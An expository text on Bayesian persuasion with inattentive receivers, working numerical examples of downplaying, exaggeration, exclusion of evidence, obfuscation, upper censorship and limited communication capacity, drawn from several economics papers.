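The secretary wants the minister to notice when no change is needed. At a *k* of 0.7, the cost to the minister of distinguishing "no change" from "increase" is 1.4 times the benefit. The secretary can lower this cost by making the "no change" message less precise, which brings its posterior closer to the other two. Lipnowski and colleagues call this *downplaying*. The secretary always reports "no change" when it is true, but also reports it in a fraction π of the cases that call for a cut or an increase.

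After a "no change" report, the probability of no change is now 1/(1 + 2π), and each extreme has probability π/(1 + 2π). The minister still chooses 0 after this report and 1 after "increase", so the benefit of keeping them apart is still 1. The squared distance between the posteriors falls from 2 to (2 + 2π + 2π²)/(1 + 2π)². Setting *k* times this distance equal to 1 and rearranging gives

π² + π = (2*k* − 1)/(4 − 2*k*).

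When *k* is 0.7, π is 0.135, so the minister is just willing to read the whole report if the secretary reports "no change" in about 13.5% of the cases that call for a cut or an increase. The only mistakes left are in those cases. They make up 9% of all decisions (two thirds of 13.5%), and each has a loss of 1, so the expected loss falls from 0.222 to 0.090.

The minister knows the rule, including how often it misleads, and takes into account that a "no change" report leaves a probability of 11% on each extreme. The minister can still read only for direction, but this is less rewarding than before because some of the evidence about direction is now reported as "no change". A minister who did so would move the budget by £576,000 instead of £667,000.

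If the secretary downplays exactly 13.5% of the extreme cases, reading everything and reading for direction give the minister the same net payoff, and by assumption the minister then does what the secretary prefers. This assumption matters little, since at 14% the minister strictly prefers to read everything and the expected loss is 0.093. At only 12%, however, the minister goes back to reading for direction, now with less evidence about it, and the expected loss rises to 0.322, which is higher than it would be with the full file.

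A secretary who has to guess *k* should therefore leave a margin. Downplaying 20.7% of the extreme cases works for any minister with a *k* of up to 0.8, at an expected loss of 0.138. That loss is unnecessary if the minister's *k* is below 0.5, because such a minister would have read the full file completely and made no mistakes. Even a hundred past decisions give only a rough estimate of an official's *k*, which seriously limits the method in practice.

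### The best signal at each attention cost

As *k* rises, the secretary has to downplay more cases. At a *k* of 6/7, or 0.857, the fraction downplayed reaches one in four and the expected loss reaches 1/6. From there on, the secretary does better with the opposite method, *exaggeration*, in which the middle state never gets its own message. The secretary reports "increase" only when an increase is right and "cut" in all other cases. After "increase", the minister adds £1 million. After "cut", the minister cuts £500,000 and is off by half a million either way, so the expected loss is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, however high *k* is.

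The minister reads this report if it passes the test. The choices are 1.5 apart and the squared distance between the posteriors is 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5, so the condition is 2.25 ≥ 1.5*k*, or *k* ≤ 1.5. With equal priors, it makes no difference whether the middle cases are grouped with the cuts or the increases.

When *k* is above 1.5, the secretary has to divide the middle cases between the two extremes. At 1.8, for example, the best split sends 79% of them to "cut" and 21% to "increase". The split becomes more even as *k* rises, until at 2 it is half and half, which is what the minister would have learned from the full file. Above 2, the minister reads nothing.

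| *k* | Best signal | Expected loss, full disclosure | Expected loss, best signal | Net payoff, full disclosure | Net payoff, best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Full disclosure | 0 | 0 | −0.267 | −0.267 |
| 0.7 | Downplaying | 0.222 | 0.090 | −0.378 | −0.451 |
| 1.0 | Exaggeration, all middle cases to one side | 0.222 | 0.167 | −0.444 | −0.500 |
| 1.8 | Exaggeration, middle cases split | 0.222 | 0.205 | −0.622 | −0.667 |
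| 2.5 | No information | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

Withholding helps most when *k* is just above 0.5, where the full file would leave an expected loss of 0.222 and very slight downplaying brings it close to zero. By *k* = 1.8, the improvement is less than a tenth. Downplaying leads to rare mistakes of a full million, while exaggeration leads to frequent mistakes of about half that size. Under the squared loss, one large mistake is as bad as four that are half the size. A department that feared large mistakes more than this would want to switch to exaggeration sooner.

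The cutoffs of 0.5 and 2 hold for any prior, but the two between them depend on it. When cuts and increases are equally likely and no change has a prior probability of *m*, downplaying gives way to exaggeration at 2/[¾(1 + *m*)² + 1], and the secretary starts splitting the middle cases at 2/(3*m*² + 1). If *m* is 60%, these cutoffs fall to 0.685 and 0.962. All four cutoffs are specific to the squared-distance cost, which Lipnowski and colleagues chose because it made the problem solvable. With a mutual information cost, the minister would never read until certain, so even the first regime would differ. Withholding information can also help under other costs, for the same reason.

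### All the details or an executive summary

Bloedel and Segal study a receiver who chooses between two actions when the state can take any value in a range. They use mutual information to measure the receiver's effort in deciphering the sender's message. When sender and receiver share the same aims, the sender's only problem is that the receiver will not try hard enough. Bloedel and Segal also consider senders with conflicting aims, who may use detail to distract the receiver.

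To illustrate their solution, suppose that extending the programme has a net benefit of −6, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 or 6, all equally likely, and that rejecting it brings 0. Each nat of information lowers the minister's payoff by 1. Extending and rejecting are equally attractive beforehand, so the simple logit rule applies. When the stakes are *x*, the minister makes the right choice with probability exp(*x*)/[exp(*x*) + 1].

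With all the details, the minister gets 62% of the smallest cases right, 88% of the middle ones and 99.8% of the largest. An executive summary would contain only the word "extend" or "reject". The minister knows that 2.83 is at stake on average, decides how closely to listen based on that average, and understands the word correctly 94% of the time. This greatly improves accuracy in the smallest cases, where little depends on the decision, but the minister now gets one in eighteen of the largest cases wrong.

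The secretary can do better by combining the two. The briefing gives only a recommendation when the benefit or harm is 2 or 6, and the exact figure when it is 0.5. A bare recommendation now means that 4 is at stake on average, and the minister follows it 98% of the time.

| Briefing | Right when 0.5 is at stake | Right when 2 is at stake | Right when 6 is at stake | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
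| All the details | 62% | 88% | 99.8% | 0.147 |
| Recommendation only | 94% | 94% | 94% | 0.157 |
| Recommendation for 2 and 6, details for 0.5 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 0.111 |

Bloedel and Segal find this pattern in general. In Bloedel's summary, the sender gives a definite recommendation in extreme states, where the correct action is clear-cut, and full information in intermediate states (those close to the break-even point), where the receiver can work out the action alone. In their 2021 abstract, Bloedel and Segal describe the same result in terms of stakes, with the sender pooling the medium- and high-stakes states and revealing the low-stakes ones.

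The gain comes from the medium-stakes cases. A minister who sees that only 2 is at stake gives moderate attention, but one who can't tell 2 from 6 gives nearly as much as if 6 were at stake. Total attention rises from 0.345 to 0.412 nats. Adding the smallest cases to the pool would raise it further, to 0.479 nats, but a third of that attention would go to cases where only 0.5 is at stake. Because the average stakes would be lower, the minister would listen less carefully to every recommendation, and the expected loss would go back up from 0.111 to 0.157.

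The result also departs from the standard theory of persuasion, in which the receiver absorbs every report in full, so a sender never has to tell a judge more than "convict" or "acquit". An inattentive receiver will sometimes miss or ignore a recommendation, so the sender also has to consider how much attention each message attracts.

The example doesn't depend on whether the minister's effort goes into deciphering the message or into learning about the programme. The recommendation follows from the facts without random errors, so there is no noise to decipher and both tasks take the same amount of attention. The amounts differ for a signal like downplaying, where the secretary sometimes reports "no change" at random. A minister who had to decipher that report would also spend attention on the randomness, so the 13.5% in the budget example applies only to someone who learns from data.

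### When the receiver has a fixed capacity

All these gains disappear if the minister has a fixed capacity, because sender and receiver then no longer disagree. If the minister has two hours and no other use for them, both the minister and the secretary want the best decision possible in that time. The minister can choose to learn from the full folder anything the secretary could induce the minister to learn from a filtered one. Bloedel and Segal prove in one line that the sender should offer the largest possible set of information, because the receiver can freely discard any of it.

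In the budget example, the downplayed report uses 0.515 units of squared distance, while reading the full file for direction only uses 0.222. A minister with a capacity of exactly 0.515 would have no reason to stop at 0.222. With the full file, this minister could reproduce the downplayed report by reading selectively, and would reduce the expected loss to 0.090 or lower without help.

So the case for withholding depends on a receiver who could read more and prefers not to. If skipping a page takes no effort, as these models assume, an official who has forty papers and will read for the full two hours available should get all of them. But real readers have to look at a page to find out that they can skip it. An index or a good order of papers saves them some of that effort, and leaving out plainly irrelevant papers may too. This is the kind of filter Simon had in mind, and it can help even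 when capacity is fixed. The filters of Lipnowski and colleagues and of Bloedel and Segal instead raise the amount of attention the receiver is willing to give.

### Why shared aims do not replace commitment

Bloedel and Segal find that commitment matters even when the sender has no wish to mislead anyone about the decision, because the sender still has a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the secretary reads the papers first and then decides what to tell the minister. The papers show a benefit of 2. If the secretary reports this, the minister will make the right decision 88% of the time. If the minister believed the benefit was 6, this would rise to 99.8%. The secretary wants the right decision and gives no weight to the minister's extra effort, so the secretary says 6. The secretary has the same reason to say 6 when the benefit is 0.5. The minister soon learns that "6" can mean any benefit,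 and takes it to mean only "extend".

Without commitment, the sender can truthfully convey at most whether the state is positive or negative, and therefore which action is better. The secretary has no reason to distort this, because the wrong action would hurt both the secretary and the minister. In the example, the minister gets only the executive summary and has an expected loss of 0.157, compared with 0.147 under honest full disclosure and 0.111 under the best of the three briefings. Information is lost in much the same way in an office where everyone marks their submissions "urgent", although everyone there may want good decisions.

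Downplaying also requires commitment. When the papers show that the budget should rise, a secretary who is free to choose will report "increase", because "no change" would lead to a mistake. But if the secretary never downplays, a "no change" report leaves no doubt, and the minister goes back to reading only for direction. The secretary therefore has to stick to a rule that produces a bad decision in some cases so that the minister will read properly in every case.

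### Excluding evidence from trials

Courts in common-law countries have long used a filter of this kind. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jeremy Bentham devoted a large part of an 1827 treatise to attacking such exclusions. The usual defence is that jurors overreact to some kinds of evidence. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, give another, which holds even if jurors reason perfectly, as long as evaluating evidence takes effort.

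In one example, a juror must decide whether a car was travelling at more than 50 miles per hour. Any speed between 0 and 100 is equally likely, and a wrong verdict gives the juror a payoff of −100. The first piece of evidence is easy to follow, with an attention cost of 5, and shows whether the speed was below 20. The second has an attention cost of 35 and shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50, so a juror who attends to both can always reach the right verdict.

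| Evidence the juror evaluates | Wrong verdicts | Juror's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −50 |
| First piece only | 30% | −35 |
| Second piece only | 10% | −45 |
| Both | 0% | −40 |

A juror who has access to both pieces of evidence stops after the easy one and gets 30% of verdicts wrong. If the judge excludes the easy piece, the juror's best option is to work through the hard one, and wrong verdicts fall to 10%. The two-state theorem does not apply here because the evidence distinguishes four ranges of speed, even though there are only two possible verdicts.

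Unlike the flexible reader in the budget example, Lester and colleagues' juror either examines a piece of evidence in full, which takes a set amount of effort, or ignores it. A folder of separate papers is arguably closer to the juror's case, at least if the minister reads each paper either completely or not at all. The secretary then only has to decide which papers to leave out.

Better evidence can lead to worse decisions if it makes the receiver stop looking sooner. If the easy piece showed only whether the speed was below 10 but took the same attention to evaluate, it would give the juror a payoff of −45 on its own. The juror would therefore evaluate both pieces, for a payoff of −40, and every verdict would be right. If this cruder piece were then improved to show also whether the speed was below 20, the juror would stop there and be wrong 30% of the time. A clearer chart on the first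 page of a briefing could similarly lead to a worse decision if the minister learns just enough from it to stop reading.

Excluding evidence can't help when the pieces are all *complements*, each worth more in the presence of the others, and evaluating one makes the next no harder to evaluate. A coded ledger and its key are an example. Exclusion can help when the pieces are *substitutes*, such as a toll record and a parking ticket that both place the defendant's car in New York. Lester and colleagues think complements are more typical of continental courts, where one judge assembles the case, while the two sides of a common-law trial tend to produce substitutes. This would explain why the power to exclude evidence developed mainly in common-law systems. Submissions from two rival departments probably resemble the common-law trial more than a file put together by one analyst does.

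Whether to exclude a piece of evidence depends on everything else in the file, so Lester and colleagues favour wide discretion for the judge rather than fixed rules of exclusion. This discretion is compatible with the need for commitment in their model, because the judge decides before anyone has evaluated the evidence. The judge knows only how informative and how demanding each piece is on average, and so can't select evidence by its result. A private secretary could get a similar effect by choosing papers for their methods and length before looking at their conclusions.

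### Is such filtering paternalistic?

In the budget example with a *k* of 0.7, filtering cuts the expected loss from 0.222 to 0.090 but raises the attention cost from 0.156 to 0.360, so the minister's net payoff falls from −0.378 to −0.451. With the full file, the minister could have read exactly what the filtered report contains but chose to read something else. So no filter of this kind can raise the receiver's net payoff, and a minister who understood the model would ask for the full file.

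When *k* is between 1.5 and 2, the best filter leaves the minister with a net payoff of −0.667, the same as with no briefing. The extra effort offsets the minister's entire gain from the better decision. It can't exceed that gain, because the minister can always leave the folder closed.

The objection is that the secretary overrides the minister's judgement about how to spend the minister's time. For jurors, Lester and colleagues answer that other people also depend on the verdict. A juror weighs the effort against their own stake in being right, which is far smaller than what the defendant and the public have at stake. A judge who excludes evidence is using one of the few available means to make jurors do a job that mostly benefits others, rather than protecting them from themselves.

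The same reply works for the minister. Filtering lowers the expected loss by 0.132 and raises the attention cost by 0.205. Even counting the minister's extra effort in full, filtering is worthwhile if the decision matters at least 1.55 times as much to everyone affected, including the minister, as it does to the minister alone. A vaccination budget seems likely to meet that condition easily. The secretary can also take some of the minister's effort into account. In the online appendix to *Attention Management* (2019), Lipnowski and colleagues point out that a best signal still exists when the sender counts part of the receiver's attention cost. In this example, a secretary who gave that cost up to 64% of its full weight would still prefer the downplayed report to the full file.

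The reply is much weaker when the receiver is the main person affected. Lipnowski and colleagues compare their sender to a doctor who cares only about how good a patient's medical decisions are. The patient both does the reading and lives with the decision, so if the patient would rather read less and accept a somewhat worse decision, the doctor needs some other reason to interfere. One reason may be that the patient reasons badly. *Paternalistic Information Design*, by Braghieri, studies a hospital that reports test results to a patient who draws overly pessimistic conclusions. The hospital can secure the best outcome only if it can sort results into broad categories that lead the patient to the right action despite the bias and lose none of the information's value. That filter corrects for a mistake in the patient's thinking. The minister in the budget example makes no such mistake, so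 a secretary can't justify the filter by claiming to interpret the evidence better.

In the model, handing over the filtered report but keeping the full file available on request cancels the benefit of filtering, because a minister with a *k* of 0.7 would ask for the file, read it for direction only and return to an expected loss of 0.222. The secretary could instead release the file after the decision, which would preserve the minister's incentive to read and still let others check whether the secretary had followed the rule.

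## Working out what a sender with its own aim would show

A private secretary who wants the vaccination programme extended regardless of its merits is in the same position as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, except that the minister can decide not to read. The prosecutor example shows most simply what difference this makes if we assume that reading takes effort for the judge.

### Why the judge ignores the old report

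As before, 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She now gets 0.5 for convicting a guilty defendant, −0.5 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. If she believes the probability of guilt is *x*, the expected value of a conviction to her is therefore *x* − 0.5. This halves the stakes of the earlier version but leaves her threshold for convicting at one half. Her attention cost is *k* times the average of (*x* − 0.3)², the squared change in her belief. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* uses the same formula. The formula counts the change in only one probability, so these values of *k* are not comparable with those in the budget example.

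The prosecutor's old report, which won 60 convictions, left the judge no better off than if she had acquitted everyone. If reading it takes any effort, she leaves it unread and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

If the prosecutor marked 29 innocent defendants "guilty" instead of 30, the judge would gain slightly from the report, but not enough to make her read it. At a *k* of 0.25, she would be 50.8% sure of guilt after a "guilty" report, and she reads nothing unless that figure is above 51.1%.

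### The best report for an inattentive judge

Suppose the report leaves the judge with a belief of *a* after "innocent" and *b* after "guilty". She could save effort by reading a little less carefully, so that a few "guilty" reports look to her like "innocent" ones. Each report she misses in this way loses her *b* − 0.5, the value of a conviction. By the same reasoning as in the budget example, it saves her *k*(*b* − *a*)² in attention. She therefore reads the whole report only if

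*k*(*b* − *a*)² ≤ *b* − 0.5.

A similar condition, with 0.5 − *a* on the right-hand side, keeps her from missing "innocent" reports, but every report the prosecutor would choose here easily satisfies it.

Beliefs have to average to 0.3, so the share of defendants convicted is (0.3 − *a*)/(*b* − *a*). The prosecutor makes this as large as possible and leaves the judge only just willing to read everything, which turns the condition into an equation. If *d* stands for the gap *b* − *a*, then *b* = 0.5 + *kd*², and the conviction rate becomes

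1 − 0.2/*d* − *kd*.

This is highest when *kd*² = 0.2, which puts *b* at 0.7 for any *k* above about 0.41. Since *a* can't be negative, it stays at zero for any smaller *k*, and *b* is the smaller solution of *kb*² = *b* − 0.5.

| *k* | Belief in guilt after "innocent" | Belief in guilt after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 | Convictions, full disclosure | Right verdicts | Right verdicts, full disclosure |
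|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.59 | 51 | 30 | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 37 | 30 | 85% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 11 | 10 | 74% | 75% |

At a *k* of 0.25, the prosecutor still marks all 30 guilty defendants "guilty", but only 21 innocent ones. Marking more would reduce convictions. If the prosecutor marked 55 defendants "guilty", the judge would skim, miss about 13 of those reports and convict only 42.

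More surprisingly, at 0.5 the prosecutor lets about four guilty defendants go. A completely reliable "innocent" report would widen the gap between the judge's beliefs after the two reports, and so require more attention. The judge would give that attention only if the "guilty" report were completely reliable too, which is full disclosure and brings 30 convictions. By clearing a few guilty defendants, the prosecutor can still get 11 innocent ones convicted, for a total of 37 convictions.

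So a biased sender may have to be more honest with a reader for whom reading takes effort. When *k* rises from 0 to 0.5, the number of innocent people the judge convicts falls from 30 to 11, although the prosecutor's aims stay the same.

This works only until *k* reaches about 0.41, where the share of right verdicts peaks at 87%. Beyond that, the "guilty" report gets no more reliable and the "innocent" report gets worse. When *k* is above 1.25, the judge reads nothing, whatever the prosecutor offers. At every *k* in the table, she would also do better with full disclosure.

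### Who benefits from the judge's inattention

The judge's net payoff from the prosecutor's report is *k*(0.3 − *a*)². When attention is free, this is zero because the prosecutor keeps all the benefit of the investigation. As *k* increases, the payoff rises to 0.037 at *k* = 0.41 and then falls back to zero. A judge who always deals with this prosecutor is therefore better off if she finds reading moderately hard. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) describes inattention in this setting as a commitment not to listen unless the sender provides enough useful information.

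A judge who could read without effort would like to make the same threat, but it wouldn't be credible, because once the report was on her desk she would have no reason not to look at it. The threat is credible when it comes from an official who is known to be overworked.

Wei (2021), in *Persuasion under costly learning*, proved the general result for two states, two actions and any posterior-separable attention cost. The sender needs only two messages, and the receiver reads them in full. If the receiver's prior already favours the sender's preferred action, the sender discloses nothing. Otherwise the sender restricts the receiver's learning, leaving them with strictly less information than they would have chosen under full disclosure. At a *k* of 1 the restriction is slight. The judge would stop at beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75 under full disclosure, and the prosecutor holds her to 0.25 and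 0.70. When attention costs are small, however, the sender provides more information than if attention were free.

The prosecutor has to know *k* to find the best report, but a wrong guess does less damage than in the budget example. A prosecutor who prepares for a *k* of 0.25 and meets a judge with a *k* of 0.5 gets 31 convictions instead of 37. The judge's response changes gradually because she can miss a few more or a few fewer reports, whereas the minister switched abruptly from reading everything to reading only for direction.

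### If the sender sets the cost, or the receiver can investigate

The prosecutor decides what the report contains but not how hard it is to read. In Linhares and Monte's model, the sender is a firm that leaves all the facts about its product available and chooses only how much effort a customer must spend per nat of information. The firm makes this choice before it knows whether the product suits the customer. It can increase the effort by, for example, making the facts harder to find, shortening the time to decide, or adding irrelevant material.

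Suppose an analyst has this power over the minister's file and wants the programme extended. The programme has a 30% chance of working. Extending it gives the minister a payoff of 2 if it works and −1 if it fails, so the minister extends it when the chance of success is at least one third. With a perfectly clear file, the minister extends 30% of such programmes, all of which work. With an impossibly difficult file, the minister relies on the prior and extends none. The analyst does best with a file of intermediate difficulty, where each nat of information the minister takes in reduces the minister's payoff by about 1.26. The minister then extends 37% of such programmes, and roughly two in five of those fail.

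Now suppose the minister loses 2 instead of 1 from a failed programme. The minister then wants to be at least 50% sure that the programme works before extending it, so any obfuscation lowers the share of programmes extended below 30%, and the analyst makes the file as clear as possible. Linhares and Monte conclude from cases like this that a generous refund or replacement policy makes customers less careful and can make obfuscation profitable, while higher losses from bad purchases can push the firm towards full transparency.

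In the prosecutor's case, the difficulty of reading the report protected the judge, because the prosecutor had to make the report worth the effort. That protection depends on the prosecutor being unable to change how hard the report is to read. An AI system or a press office that controls a document's layout as well as its content can change that too, and neither model describes a sender that controls both.

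In another variant, the judge can order her own tests after reading the prosecutor's report. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, model a receiver who absorbs the sender's message without effort and can then pay to learn more. The sender does best by providing enough information that the receiver never wants to buy more.

Suppose the judge's own tests have the squared-distance cost, with a *k* of 1. She would then investigate whenever her belief in guilt was between 0.25 and 0.75, and an investigation would clear some of the defendants. The prosecutor's best report raises her belief to 0.75, which allows 40 convictions, including ten of innocent defendants. She gets 90% of verdicts right without ordering any tests. If *k* were 2, she would convict at a belief of 0.625 without investigating, and the prosecutor would get 48 convictions.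 So a low cost of investigation restrains the prosecutor, whereas in the earlier case a high cost of reading did.

The threat of further learning always hurts the sender. It helps the receiver when there are two states and two actions, but Matysková and Montes show that in larger problems it can hurt the receiver too.

### Detail as a distraction

Bloedel and Segal also find that, with two states, a sender who cares only about the receiver's action provides more information when attention takes effort. With many states, they find that the sender supplies detailed messages that exploit the receiver's inattention and lead to mistakes. Their main example is a seller with a fixed price who advertises a product, as Amazon does with its recommendations.

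Suppose the vaccination programme has a net benefit of 2, −1.5 or −10, all equally likely, and rejecting it brings 0. Without a briefing, the minister would reject it. Each nat of information lowers the minister's payoff by 1, and the analyst who prepares the briefing wants the programme extended in every case.

If attention were free, the analyst would recommend extension whenever the benefit was 2 or −1.5, and in 5% of the cases where it was −10. This recommendation would leave the minister exactly indifferent about extending the programme, and the minister would extend it 68% of the time. With an attention cost, the minister would ignore the recommendation, for the same reason as the judge.

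The analyst could instead recommend extension only when it is the right decision. Among briefings with two messages, this honest recommendation is best for the analyst, but giving the exact figure each time is better still. The logit rule, with its weights, gives these results.

| | Honest recommendation | All the details |
|---|---|---|
| Extends when the benefit is 2 | 69% | 73% |
| Extends when it is −1.5 | 0.1% | 7.6% |
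| Extends when it is −10 | 0.1% | almost never |
| Extends overall | 23% | 27% |
| Attention, in nats | 0.327 | 0.299 |
| Decision quality | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| Net payoff | 0.128 | 0.151 |

When the analyst says only "reject", the minister knows that extending the programme would bring an average loss of 5.75, and takes great care not to misread the advice. When the analyst gives the figures, the minister is even more careful about −10 but less careful about −1.5, because a mistake there does less harm. This is a sensible way to save effort, but all the mistakes at −1.5 are extensions, which is what the analyst wants. They also make the minister more inclined to extend in general. This raises the weight on extension in the logit rule, so the minister extends more of the good programmes too.

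In this example full disclosure is the analyst's best briefing, since no mixture of the three cases would lead to more extensions. A rule requiring full disclosure would therefore change nothing. Asking the minister which briefing is better would not help either. The minister would choose the detailed one, because the effort it saves outweighs the loss in decision quality, while a well-meaning secretary choosing between the two would pick the recommendation.

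The loss in decision quality is small, and it isn't inevitable. If the middle figure were −1 instead of −1.5, the details would still lead to more mistaken extensions, but the minister would also approve enough additional good programmes that decisions would be slightly better overall than under the recommendation. Bloedel and Segal's result concerns the sender's best choice, so it doesn't imply that every detailed briefing from a biased source does harm.

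Detail about bad cases helps this sender for a general reason: the chance that the minister extends the programme follows an S-shaped curve as the benefit implied by a message rises. The curve is nearly flat when the evidence is strongly against extension, steep where the minister is undecided, and flat again at the top. On the lower part of the curve, splitting one piece of bad news into a mild version and a terrible version raises the average chance of extension, because that chance is already so low that the terrible version can barely reduce it. On the upper part, splitting good news into good and excellent lowers the average. The sender therefore wants detail about the bad cases and a single vague message for the good ones.

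The prosecutor can't use this trick because the defendant is either guilty or innocent, so there is no mildly bad news for the judge to be careless about. The prosecutor can get her to read only by making the report more useful. Bloedel and Segal obtain both results with the same attention cost, so the difference must come from the number of states. Real programmes nearly always have more than two possible outcomes, so the reassuring result for the judge probably applies less often in a ministry.

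In Bloedel and Segal's 2021 abstract, the sender distracts the receiver with detail about states in which the two prefer different actions. A well-meaning sender also mixes detail with recommendations, but gives detail only when little depends on the decision.

### Winning attention as well as approval

Bloedel and Segal's minister can read one figure more carefully than another, whereas Dall'Ara's receiver chooses only how likely they are to take in the report as a whole. The sender therefore has to get the receiver's attention, which Dall'Ara calls the extensive margin of persuasion, and lead an attentive receiver to the action the sender wants, which is the intensive margin.

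The sender also doesn't know a given receiver's cutoff *c* or cost of effort. A receiver approves the programme if its expected value is above *c*. A more informative report makes effort more worthwhile, so it attracts more attention. Dall'Ara cites evidence that awareness of a product rises with the informative content of its advertisements.

Only receivers whose cutoffs are near the value they expect beforehand make an effort to read. Someone with a very low cutoff will approve without reading, and someone with a very high one will refuse, so neither has much reason to read. A persuasive report can therefore fail with the most sceptical officials because they never open it.

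Dall'Ara's main finding about what to disclose is that the sender does best with *upper censorship*. The sender reports the exact value of the programme if it is below some threshold, and otherwise reports only that it is above the threshold. The result holds if the receivers' cutoffs have a single-peaked distribution, meaning that one cutoff is the most common and others are rarer the further they are from it.

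A sender who wants approval can gain by hiding how good the best programmes are. Suppose a programme's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Officials' cutoffs for approval range from 0.5 to 0.9 and are most often around 0.7, with frequency falling linearly on either side. With full disclosure and effortless attention, the average official approves 30% of programmes. The sender can raise this to 36% by revealing exact values only below 0.54. Every better programme gets the same message, "above 0.54", which implies an average value of 0.77.

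A programme worth 0.6 would persuade only one official in eight on its own merits, but under the vague message it persuades 78%. A programme worth 0.95 would have persuaded everyone and now persuades only 78%, though this loss is much smaller than the gain on the mediocre programmes. In effect, the sender uses the surplus appeal of the excellent programmes to get the mediocre ones approved. The sender loses little by revealing the poor programmes, because hardly any official would approve them anyway, and including them in the vague message would lower the average value of the programmes it covers.

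Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, had worked out when this pattern is best for a sender whose receiver pays full attention, and applied the result to a government that censors the media. Upper censorship is optimal for every prior if and only if the sender's marginal gain from raising the receiver's expectation never rises again once it has begun to fall. A single-peaked distribution of cutoffs meets this condition, because raising the expected value wins over the most officials near the peak.

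Dall'Ara shows that the pattern still holds when receivers must make an effort, and that the sender reveals more when effort has a small cost than when attention is free. In the example, the cost is proportional to effort, so each official reads either everything or nothing.

| Cost of full effort | Best threshold | Officials who read | Approvals, best report | Approvals, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
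| 0 | 0.54 | All | 36.3% | 30.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 75% | 32.9% | 29.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 65% | 25.2% | 24.8% |

As with the prosecutor, attention costs push the sender towards disclosure and remove most of the potential gain from censorship. The officials with the highest cutoffs stop reading. If the sender kept the threshold at 0.54 when the cost of effort was 0.03, even more of them would stop, and approvals would fall to 24%.

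Dall'Ara proves that the sender gains nothing by offering a choice of briefings, such as a cautious one for sceptics and an upbeat one for enthusiasts. For any menu from which each official picks the briefing they prefer, there is one briefing for everybody that leads to the same effort and the same decisions.

Some senders value attention for its own sake. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Dall'Ara again considers a dictator who owns a country's media and earns advertising revenue from the audience. The dictator may split the vague message into two, say "good" and "excellent", while still reporting bad news exactly. The extra message gives sceptical viewers a reason to watch, since only "excellent" could change their minds. Two thresholds let the dictator adjust how many people watch separately from how many of them the news persuades, whereas a single threshold would determine both.

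Upper censorship is also the best policy in Bloedel and Segal's model, but for a different reason. Their sender faces an S-shaped response because an inattentive receiver makes random mistakes. Dall'Ara's sender faces one partly because officials have different cutoffs, which they would have even if they all read everything. So if a sender gives precise figures for every bad result but only a vague "meets the standard" for every good one, an observer can't tell from this whether the sender is responding to inattention or to differences in cutoffs.

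### Persuasion through a narrow channel

All these receivers decide how much information to take in. Sometimes the limit is instead on how much the sender can communicate, as when a board gives a firm an hour to present twenty projects. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) studies a sender who must persuade the receiver on many separate decisions through a channel that carries a limited number of messages and may garble them.

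In the example, each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The board gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 7 by approving a bad one, so it approves a project only if it is at least 7/8 sure that the project is good. The firm wants as many approvals as possible. If it can send one yes-or-no message per project, it recommends all the good projects and one in seven of the bad ones, and the board approves 4/7 of all projects, or about 57%.

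Now the board allows only one message for every two projects. The firm could present half of the projects and drop the rest, which would get 2/7 of all projects approved, or 29%. It does better by grouping all the projects in pairs and giving each pair one message. The firm always recommends a pair if both projects are good, never if both are bad, and one time in six if only one is good. A recommended pair then has two good projects with probability 6/8 and one with probability 2/8, so each project in it is good with probability 7/8, and the board approves both. The firm recommends a third of all pairs, so 33% of projects are approved.

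Larger bundles do better still. As the number of projects grows, with half as many messages as projects, the firm can get close to 52% approved, but no further. Le Treust and Tomala find this limit by ignoring the details of the code and requiring only that the messages carry no more mutual information about the projects than the channel can transmit, which here is half a bit per project. If the board approves a share *q* of projects, and a rejected project is good with probability *p*, the two conditions are

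0.5 = *q* × 7/8 + (1 − *q*)*p*,

0.5 = *q* H(7/8) + (1 − *q*) H(*p*).

The first keeps the average belief at the prior, and the second sets the remaining uncertainty at half a bit per project, down from one bit at the start. The solution is *q* = 0.519 and *p* = 0.095. With enough messages, every rejected project would be bad, but that would take 0.69 bits per project. With only half a bit, the firm has to let some good projects go, much as the prosecutor did.

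Entropy enters this model in an unusual way. Le Treust and Tomala don't assume that anybody pays for information in proportion to mutual information. They start with a limit on messages, and the proportional cost appears in the solution as a shadow cost, like the one that Matějka and McKay describe for a receiver with a fixed capacity. The best payoff under the limit is the height of the string over a modified graph, from which one subtracts a constant price for each bit:

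*v*(μ) − *t*[H(μ₀) − H(μ)].

In the example, the price *t* is about 0.41 approvals per bit. A firm with unlimited time that had to give up this many approvals for each bit would choose the same two beliefs. This justifies the entropy cost better than intuition does, at least where a sender handles many similar, independent decisions and can design all the messages jointly. For a single pair of projects, the limit of 52% is far too optimistic.

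The board gains nothing from keeping the meeting short. It is still exactly 7/8 sure whenever it approves, so it does no better than if it rejected every project. The judge benefited from her limited attention because she could refuse to read, so the prosecutor had to make reading worth her while. The board in Le Treust and Tomala's model listens to every message it has time for, so the firm doesn't need to offer it anything more. A strict page limit may therefore do little to help an official get better evidence from an interested party, unless there is a real possibility that the pages will go unread.

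For a single decision, the limit might be a form with only a few boxes to tick. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* studies a sender who can use only *k* different messages (*k* is no longer a cost here). One more message can increase the sender's payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times its current value. If the form has five boxes, a sixth could raise the payoff by up to half, but if it has 21, another could raise it by at most a tenth.

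## Releasing information over time to keep the receiver listening

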